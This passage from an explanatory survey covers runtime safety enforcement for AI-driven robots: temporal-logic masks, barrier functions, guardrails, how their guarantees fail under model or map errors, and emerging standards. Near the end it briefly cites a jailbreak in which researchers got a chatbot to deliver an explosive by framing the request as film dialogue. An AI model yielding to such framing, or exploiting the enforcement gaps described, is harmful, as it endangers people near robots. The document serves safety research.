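Here $\mathbf{a}^k$ is the chunk with $k$ refinement steps left, $\mu$ is the model's own refinement, $\lambda$ sets the steering strength, and the last term is random noise. After the last refinement, the software shifts the chunk a few more times in the same way.

The test task was to drop a can into a box while keeping it within 5° of upright. Over 50 simulated runs, the share of runs with a violation fell from 84% to 4%, and the robot completed the task every time. Drawing several chunks and picking the one with the highest robustness barely helped, with violations in 82% of runs. The 4% is two runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%. The method also does not guarantee that the final chunk satisfies the rule.

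Steering of this kind can fail when the model could still produce any of several different movements. Suppose the robot could reach past a wine glass on the left or on the right. Early in the refinement, the best estimate of the finished movement is the average of the two, which goes straight through the glass, and the gradient there may not lead towards either safe route. Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026) identify this problem in *CS-Pi* and compare steering with two simpler methods. Rejection draws complete chunks until one is safe, which can take very long if safe chunks are rare. Projection moves a finished chunk to the nearest safe one, which is fast but can produce a movement that the model would never generate and that misses the object.

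CS-Pi combines the two. It draws a chunk and, if the chunk is unsafe, projects it to the nearest safe one. It doesn't execute the result. It mixes in fresh noise and lets the model refine the chunk again, repeating this until the model itself produces a safe chunk. If the projection moved the chunk by a distance $\delta$, the new starting point keeps a share

$$n = \frac{k}{k+\delta}$$

of the projected chunk and fills the rest with noise. With $k = 50$, a chunk that moved by 5 keeps 91%, while one that moved by 50 keeps only half. A chunk that was far from safe therefore gets more freedom to switch to another route.

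In a simulated task with obstacles around a shelf, CS-Pi completed 81% of runs without a collision, compared with 55% for projection, 35% for rejection and 32% for steering. Rejection was limited to 100 draws and needed about 32 times as many passes through the model as CS-Pi. On a physical arm, CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, projection in 8 and steering in 5, but there were too few trials to show whether CS-Pi outperforms projection.

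CS-Pi's loop is not proven to converge. In the obstacle tests, if the model did not produce a safe chunk within a fixed number of attempts, CS-Pi executed the projected one. Bhattacharya and colleagues also note that every method they tested considers only the current chunk, so the robot can commit to a route that is safe for now but has no safe continuation. Meeting a charger deadline 60 steps away would also require something like Yüksel and Aksaray's second policy.

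*Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) applies the same correction during training and deployment, so the model learns to work with it. This loses the advantage of not having to retrain the model.

### Combining learned skills by formula

Robustness can't steer a robot towards every goal. For "eventually, the light is on", robustness might stay at −1 until the light comes on, whether the arm moves towards the switch or away from it. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) replaces robustness with a learned prediction of what each movement will lead to.

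In one method, a pre-trained diffusion policy proposes several action chunks, 32 in one experiment. A small network, trained on the same demonstrations as the policy, predicts which event each chunk will cause next, such as the drawer opening or the light coming on. An automaton built from the LTL formula tracks the robot's progress. A state that is $d$ transitions from completion has the value $\gamma^d$, and the software executes the chunk with the highest expected value.

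For the rule "open the drawer, then switch on the light", with $\gamma = 0.5$, the starting state is two transitions from completion and has a value of 0.25. Opening the drawer would raise the value to 0.5. If one chunk has an 80% chance of leading to an open drawer, its expected value is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.45$. A chunk that moves the robot toward the light switch and has only a 10% chance of opening the drawer has an expected value of 0.275, so the robot tries to open the drawer first.

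The policy learned from six hours of people operating a simulated arm and never received a formula. On six combined instructions with 50 runs each, it satisfied the formula in 94.3% of runs on average. Three further tests added a safety rule, such as keeping the gripper open. The robot completed the task and kept the rule in only 14% of these runs, but in 92.7% when the software also adjusted the chosen chunk by its robustness. On a physical arm, the robot repeated a cycle of pouring into the left bowl, then the right, in all five trials, although no demonstration contained the cycle. The method looks only one event ahead, and its developers state that it doesn't guarantee that the formula will be satisfied.

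### Rules for language-model planners

Some robots use a language model to write a plan of steps such as "walk to the bathroom", which other software carries out. A temporal rule is easy to check against such a plan because each step has a simple, known effect, so the check doesn't require a model of motors or braking.

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) connected such a check to GPT-4. A language model translates the owner's rules into LTL, a person verifies the formulas, and an automaton tracks the plan. The software removes any next step that would break a rule and tells the planner why. In one example, the robot had to enter the bedroom before the living room, and the living room before the bathroom. The planner first proposed the bathroom, then proposed the living room, and produced the correct order after two explanations.

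The explanations matter because removing a step doesn't change the planner's probabilities, so the planner is likely to produce a similar step again. Each new attempt also takes time and computing, according to *SLoSa* (2026), which trains small planners with a program that verifies their plans, so that fewer plans fail. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, another system that uses LTL and an automaton.

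A check on the plan doesn't cover how the robot carries it out. The step "walk to the kitchen" may comply with the rule "never enter the bedroom" even if the shortest route leads through the bedroom.

STeP, a system by Torshizi and colleagues, applies the rule to individual movements. A vision-language model writes an STL formula for the whole task, and the software splits the formula into stages, such as opening a drawer and picking up a bowl. Every stage includes the rules that must always hold. A conventional motion controller, which uses a dynamics model instead of a VLA, then plans each movement to follow a collision-free path and keep the robustness high. If a stage fails, the vision-language model receives the recorded robustness values and revises the plan.

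On the benchmark of 49 task-constraint pairs, STeP completed 80% without a violation, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, a small VLA. STeP had the advantage of reading the objects' positions from the simulator. A version that kept the vision-language model and the motion controller but used a cost function in place of STL is a more informative comparison, and it completed 20%.

When a ketchup bottle kept a drawer from closing, the robustness record showed that the drawer had stopped at the same partly open position. STeP solved the problem in 11 of 20 trials with this record, compared with 4 without it. But on tasks without added constraints, STeP completed 82%, while π0.5 completed 97%.

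STeP also has trouble with distant deadlines. The motion controller plans only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a deadline a minute away hardly affects its movements until the last moments. It can wait if it is early, but it can do little to catch up if it falls behind.

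## When does runtime enforcement fail, and does training still matter?

Yüksel and Aksaray's mask keeps even a badly trained model from breaking the rule, as long as the robot moves exactly as the dynamics model predicts. The guarantees for shields, backup controllers and barrier functions depend on similar conditions. When a condition is false, the enforcer keeps running, often with no sign that the guarantee no longer holds.

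| The guarantee needs | It fails when, for example, | What people may notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct dynamics model | the floor is wet or a wheel is worn | the robot's steps end away from the predicted spot | compare prediction and outcome after every step, and allow for the largest error |
| A correct position estimate | wheels slip, or two hallways look alike | the estimate jumps when the robot recognises a landmark | a margin larger than the error, or a second source such as fixed cameras |
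| A correct map | someone moves furniture or draws a boundary in the wrong place | the robot refuses to cross empty floor, or bumps into things | update the map from live sensor data |
| A check that finishes in time | the processor or network is busy | the robot brakes late and hard | a timer that slows the robot when a check is overdue |
| A safe action in every state | a person steps in the way, or the deadline is too tight | the mask removes every action, or the filter finds no solution | avoid states with no way out, and decide beforehand which rule gives way |
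| A formula that means what the owner meant | nobody thought of a certain case | the monitor reports no violation, but people complain | test the formula on recorded good and bad runs |

### A 0.2 m error against a 0.1 m margin

Suppose the home robot moves in steps of 0.2 m, and the enforcer permits a step only if it leaves the robot at least 0.1 m from the bedroom. The robot is 0.15 m from the door, but its position estimate puts it 0.35 m away.

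| Distance to bedroom | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated | 0.35 m | 0.15 m |
| True | 0.15 m | −0.05 m |

The enforcer predicts a distance of 0.15 m, which is more than 0.1 m, so it permits the step. The step actually takes the robot 5 cm into the bedroom. A monitor that uses the same position estimate logs a robustness of 0.15 and no violation. Detecting the violation would require an independent source, such as a contact sensor on the door or a person in the hall.

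A margin of 0.2 m would have blocked this step, but a wider margin on every side can close off routes the robot needs. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest giving the enforcer the shape of the uncertainty, such as an ellipsoid around the estimated position, so that it can widen the margin only in the directions where the uncertainty is larger. In a long, bare hallway, a robot may estimate its distance to the side walls to within 3 cm but its position along the hall only to within 20 cm. A bedroom door in the side wall then needs a margin of 3 cm, and a door at the far end needs 20 cm.

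### How wrong was the dynamics model in the tests?

The hard mask in SafeDec, the decoding method by Kapoor and colleagues, prevented every violation in simulation when the robot's movements matched the motion model. That model treats the robot as a unicycle, a point that drives along its heading and turns. To test the effect of model error, Kapoor and colleagues added random noise of 0.01 m and 1° to each step, or 5% of a forward step and 3.3% of a turn. They describe the resulting drop in rule satisfaction as relatively small for all three navigation models.

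The noise was also small. If 0.01 m is the standard deviation, a step that should end 3 cm outside a forbidden region ends inside it about once in 740 attempts. A heading error of 1° shifts the robot sideways by only 3.5 mm over a 0.2 m step. So the noise could cause a violation only when the robot was within a few centimetres of a boundary, and an extra margin of 3 cm would have prevented nearly all of those violations.

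Random errors also partly cancel out, but the error from a worn wheel builds up. Over 60 steps, independent errors of 0.01 m add up to about 0.08 m, while a robot that always moves 5% less than predicted ends up 0.6 m short. SafeDec looks only one step ahead and assumes accurate localisation, so it can correct for either error at the next step. The constant shortfall matters much more for Yüksel and Aksaray's method, which simulates the whole route to the charger. If the simulated route takes all 60 remaining steps, a robot that moves 5% less than predicted needs four more steps and misses the deadline.

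The noise test therefore shows that SafeDec's results don't depend on centimetre-perfect movement. It doesn't show what happens when the position estimate is off by 20 cm, the floor is slippery for a whole run or a command arrives late. It also doesn't cover map errors, because in SafeDec's main experiments the software generated the forbidden regions itself and so had their exact coordinates.

### Slow checks and missing safe actions

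Timing becomes harder when the check involves a large model, which may take seconds to produce a result. Kim and colleagues propose having a fast check act more conservatively, for example by reducing speed, until the slow one finishes.

Kim and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which the obvious safe action is dangerous. A household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and freeze the robot with the pan in its hand. They would instead have the enforcer maintain a minimum distance, 1.0 m for a hot pan compared with 0.3 m for ordinary collision avoidance. The robot would then slow down, keep away from the child and put the pan down farther away, abandoning the plan only if it couldn't keep that distance.

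Even cutting a humanoid's power can cause an accident, because robots that balance actively can fall over without it, as Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 explains in *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, a ZDNet Korea report on new safety standards for humanoids.

### Enforcing the wrong rule

A robot can do harm even when all its software works correctly. If someone falls in the bedroom and calls for help, a robot with the rule "never enter the bedroom" stays in the hall, and the monitor reports no violation.

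Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that roboticists must write the formulas their method needs, and that these can be difficult to design. Other safety layers need similar input. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) adds a safety layer to a pre-trained robot model and requires every safety condition to be expressed as a known, smooth function of the robot's state. It provides a way to generate these functions for simple manipulation tasks, but says that arbitrary constraints would have to be learned automatically.

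*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) presents CORE, which uses a vision-language model to write safety rules while the robot runs, based on what the robot currently sees. This means nobody has to describe the environment beforehand. CORE's probabilistic guarantees account for perception errors, but they don't help if the model leaves out a rule it should have written. Nobody reviews the model's rules before the robot uses them, whereas engineers can review a fixed formula in advance.

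### What safety training adds to a mask

When nobody has written a rule for a hazard, or the rule is wrong, the robot's behaviour depends on its training. An experiment by Kapoor and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. They added their decoding to SafeVLA, which Zhang and colleagues trained with safety costs, and to FLaRe, which learned only to complete tasks. They wrote STL formulas for two of SafeVLA's five hazards, fragile objects and dangerous equipment, and measured violations with SafeVLA's own cost.

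| | Safety cost | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.205 | 86.5% |
| SafeVLA with soft version | 0.060 | 86.0% |
| SafeVLA with hard mask | 0.015 | 82.0% |
| FLaRe | 0.192 | 82.0% |
| FLaRe with soft version | 0.155 | 79.0% |
| FLaRe with hard mask | 0.115 | 84.0% |

The hard mask cut SafeVLA's cost by 93% but FLaRe's by only 40%. Without a mask, the two models had almost the same cost, so for these two hazards, safety training showed a benefit only when combined with the mask.

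The hard mask should have reduced both costs to zero if the formulas matched the simulator's definition of a violation and the dynamics model was exact. The remaining cost must come from violations that the formulas don't cover or movements that the model predicts wrongly, but Kapoor and colleagues don't say which. A formula about the robot's position, for example, could miss an arm that sweeps a glass off a table or a chair that the robot pushes into a vase.

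If the mask removed exactly the part of the cost that the formulas cover, the uncovered part would be 0.015 for SafeVLA and 0.115 for FLaRe, nearly eight times as much. Safety training would then have reduced the violations that no formula covers, while the mask prevented the others. This is the best argument in these data for using both, but it is rough because a mask also changes where the robot goes next, and so which hazards it meets.

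The amounts are also tiny. If each figure is an average over 200 runs, as in most of the paper, and each step with a violation adds 1 to the cost, FLaRe's remaining cost of 0.115 comes from 23 steps in total. A single run in which the robot leans against a stove for 20 steps could account for most of them. The changes in success rate could also be due to chance, since SafeVLA's drop from 86.5% to 82.0% is a difference of nine runs and FLaRe's rise from 82.0% to 84.0% is a difference of four.

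The experiment covers only a small part of what SafeVLA learned to avoid. SafeVLA's 86.5% success rate matches the rate Zhang and colleagues report for navigation, where its total cost was 1.85. If the units are the same, fragile objects and dangerous equipment account for about a ninth of that total. Most of the rest presumably comes from narrow corners, blind spots and precariously placed objects, for which the experiment had no formulas.

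### Why do interventions make some models fail at the task?

A mask sometimes blocks the only route to the target, and training cannot help with that. But it can also put the model in a situation that it handles badly. SPOC learned by copying shortest paths, so its training data contain few examples of a robot that has just turned away from one. After such a turn, it is more likely to choose a bad action, which takes it somewhere even less familiar. PoliFormer and FLaRe were trained with reinforcement learning, in which the robot has to continue from wherever its mistakes have taken it, so they have practiced getting back on course.

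Kapoor and colleagues point out that these models base each action on the ones before it. If a filter replaces an action after the model has chosen it, the model's internal state may no longer match what the robot did.

The evidence that reinforcement learning helps is mixed. Yüksel and Aksaray's results fit the idea, since enforcing a rule reduced SPOC's task success much more than FLaRe's. But in Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, the three models hardly differed, with the hard mask lowering success by an average of 8.3 percentage points for SPOC, 7.9 for PoliFormer and 6.6 for FLaRe. The order also depended on the rule. FLaRe lost 1 point and SPOC lost 10 when the robot had to stay out of certain regions, but FLaRe lost 13.5 and SPOC lost 5 when it had to stay inside permitted regions.

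The two experiments' results may differ because they interrupt the model in different ways. Kapoor and colleagues placed regions at random, which can cut off the target for every model. Yüksel and Aksaray's rule required the robot to visit three other regions, after which the model had to resume its search from an unfamiliar place. Practice at recovering should help much more with resuming a search than with reaching a target that is cut off.

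### Training with the enforcer running

A model can adapt to interventions if the enforcer is active during training. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) tried this in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* with a small neural network that controls a simulated robot. The robot earns reward for reaching and monitoring a certain area, but it also has to visit a moving charger.

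Their enforcer is a barrier function whose margin is an amount of time. For a single charger, the margin is

$$b = \tau - \frac{D + v\,\tau}{u_{\max} - d_{\max}},$$

where $\tau$ is the time left, $D$ is the distance to the charger, $v$ is the charger's top speed, $u_{\max}$ is the robot's top speed and $d_{\max}$ is the strongest disturbance that could push against it. Suppose the robot has 40 seconds left and is 12 m away. The charger moves at up to 0.1 m/s, the robot at up to 0.6 m/s, and disturbances can slow the robot by up to 0.1 m/s. In the worst case, the charger will be 16 m away, and the robot will need 32 seconds to reach it, so the margin is 8 seconds. When the robot has several targets to visit, the formula also includes the distances between them.

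At each step, an optimiser makes the smallest correction to the network's command that stops this margin from shrinking too fast. The robot carries out the corrected command, and the training algorithm stores that command with the reward that followed, so the network learns from what the robot actually did, including the enforcer's corrections.

In one test, the robot had to visit either of two moving chargers at least once in every 90 steps, in episodes of 300 steps. It kept this rule 99.56% of the time during learning. A harder rule also required the robot to reach two randomly moving targets within set time windows and stay there for 10 steps. It kept that rule 95.2% of the time.

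Most failures were late arrivals. If the robot's speed limit leaves no command that satisfies the barrier condition, the optimiser relaxes the condition as little as possible, and the robot may reach the charger a little after the deadline. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the delay, which depends on how much the optimiser had to relax the condition. To guard against such cases, they subtract the worst disturbance from the robot's speed in the formula and start every episode from a state in which the robot can still meet all its deadlines. Even so, the robot sometimes had no action available that would keep the rule.

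The network earned less reward under either rule than a network trained without one, because the robot had to keep leaving the area where it earned reward. Yüksel and colleagues did not test a network that was trained without the enforcer and then run with it, so their results don't show how much training with the enforcer helped. The reward also did not depend on following the rule, so if someone switched the enforcer off, nothing in the network's training would make it go to the charger on time.

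These results also do not show that the approach works for a VLA. The network had four hidden layers of 256 units each, and the robot was a point that could move in any direction. Applying the method to a large pre-trained model would require fine-tuning it by reinforcement learning, which needs a simulator and testing. One round of fine-tuning might be enough for many rules if the model learned to handle interventions in general, rather than only those from one formula, but nobody has shown this yet.

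### Where should the safety measures be?

Some researchers want to build safety into the model. Kim and colleagues trace this view to the methods that companies use to align chatbots, such as training on human feedback or on a written list of principles. In robotics, for example, SafeVLA relies on what it learned from safety costs during training. A model trained this way needs no map, formula or position estimate at run time, and it may avoid hazards that nobody listed.

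Kim and colleagues object that if the model makes a wrong decision, nothing stops the motors from carrying it out. Training also covers the worst cases least, because real-world datasets contain very few catastrophic failures.

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kim and colleagues argue for separate guardrails that the model can't bypass. One checks plans before the robot starts and can ask the user what they meant. Another checks every motor command. The guardrails should share no parameters or training objectives with the model, and as little training data as possible, so that they don't repeat the model's mistakes.

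This argument is convincing for rules about measured quantities, because a limit on speed or position works the same way whatever the model does. It is weaker for rules that require understanding a scene, because the guardrail then needs a large pre-trained model of its own. Kim and colleagues concede that models from different companies may share training data and design choices, and may therefore fail in the same situations. They do not measure how often this happens, and their deployment examples are hypothetical.

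In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues call for several layers of protection that take context into account. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises their proposal as explicit rules in the model's instructions, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data about safety. Context matters because the same action can be harmless or harmful, as when a robot pours hot water into a mug or over someone's hand.

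Their main worry is deliberate misuse. In one case they cite, researchers persuaded a chatbot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as film dialogue. This kind of trick wouldn't work on a temporal-logic enforcer because it doesn't process the instructions. If the rule keeps the robot out of a building, no wording will get it in. But the enforcer also can't distinguish a bomb from a lunch box, so it would allow the delivery anywhere the robot is permitted to go.

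Kim and colleagues also say that guardrails complement training, so the two papers disagree less than it may seem. Engineers still have to decide which rules to assign to which layer. "Never enter the bedroom" suits formal enforcement because the robot can measure its position and an engineer can check the margin. "Don't pour hot water on anyone" depends on recognising a hand in time, so it will rely mostly on training and learned monitors, with a formal limit on pouring speed or arm movement as a backup.

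### What do standards and manufacturers require?

Standards bodies are working on both approaches. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a planned technical specification on AI and functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with safety functions such as automatic emergency stops. Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI used to develop safety functions, according to *Functional safety and AI systems*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. A shield around a VLA would be a conventional function guarding an AI system.

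The ISO/IEC technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) already describes methods for the same three uses. The new specification is meant to turn such descriptions into requirements, but it is unfinished. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

Another draft, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that must balance actively, including humanoids and four-legged robots. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the draft to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it wouldn't apply to a home robot. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028.

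As of late 2026, neither published scope mentions temporal logic, and neither requires manufacturers to write their rules in LTL or STL or to monitor them while the robot runs. A scope lists topics rather than detailed requirements, so the final texts could still be more specific.

Manufacturers are building hardware that could run such a monitor. NVIDIA sells a safety platform called Halos for Robotics, whose computer contains a separate safety processor with its own power supply, clocks and connections. More than 22,000 built-in mechanisms check the chip for faults, and timers and sensors detect stalled programs, wrong voltages and overheating. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is using the platform in its system for detecting people. NVIDIA also provides software that tracks robots and workers with fixed cameras, which could reveal the kind of position error that made the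 0.1 m margin insufficient.

These mechanisms address some of the conditions a runtime guarantee needs. An isolated processor can keep a check running when the main computer crashes, and a timer can detect that a check is overdue. But a chip that works perfectly can still run an enforcer with the wrong map or formula, since someone has to supply the rule, the dynamics model and the margins.

China is planning mandatory standards that would also apply in homes. The industry ministry is inviting comments from 3 to 9 December 2026 on a planned standard for the ethical design of humanoids, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Eight other planned standards cover subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety.

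Some of the proposed ethical requirements amount to temporal rules. A humanoid would have to indicate that it is a robot whenever it is switched on, which is an "always" rule. It would also need the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, which has the same form as "do not enter region 2 before visiting region 1". A three-state monitor could check the contact rule if the robot can reliably detect both the contact and the confirmation. As 周 and 张 describe it, the plan prescribes the behaviour but not how a manufacturer would check it.
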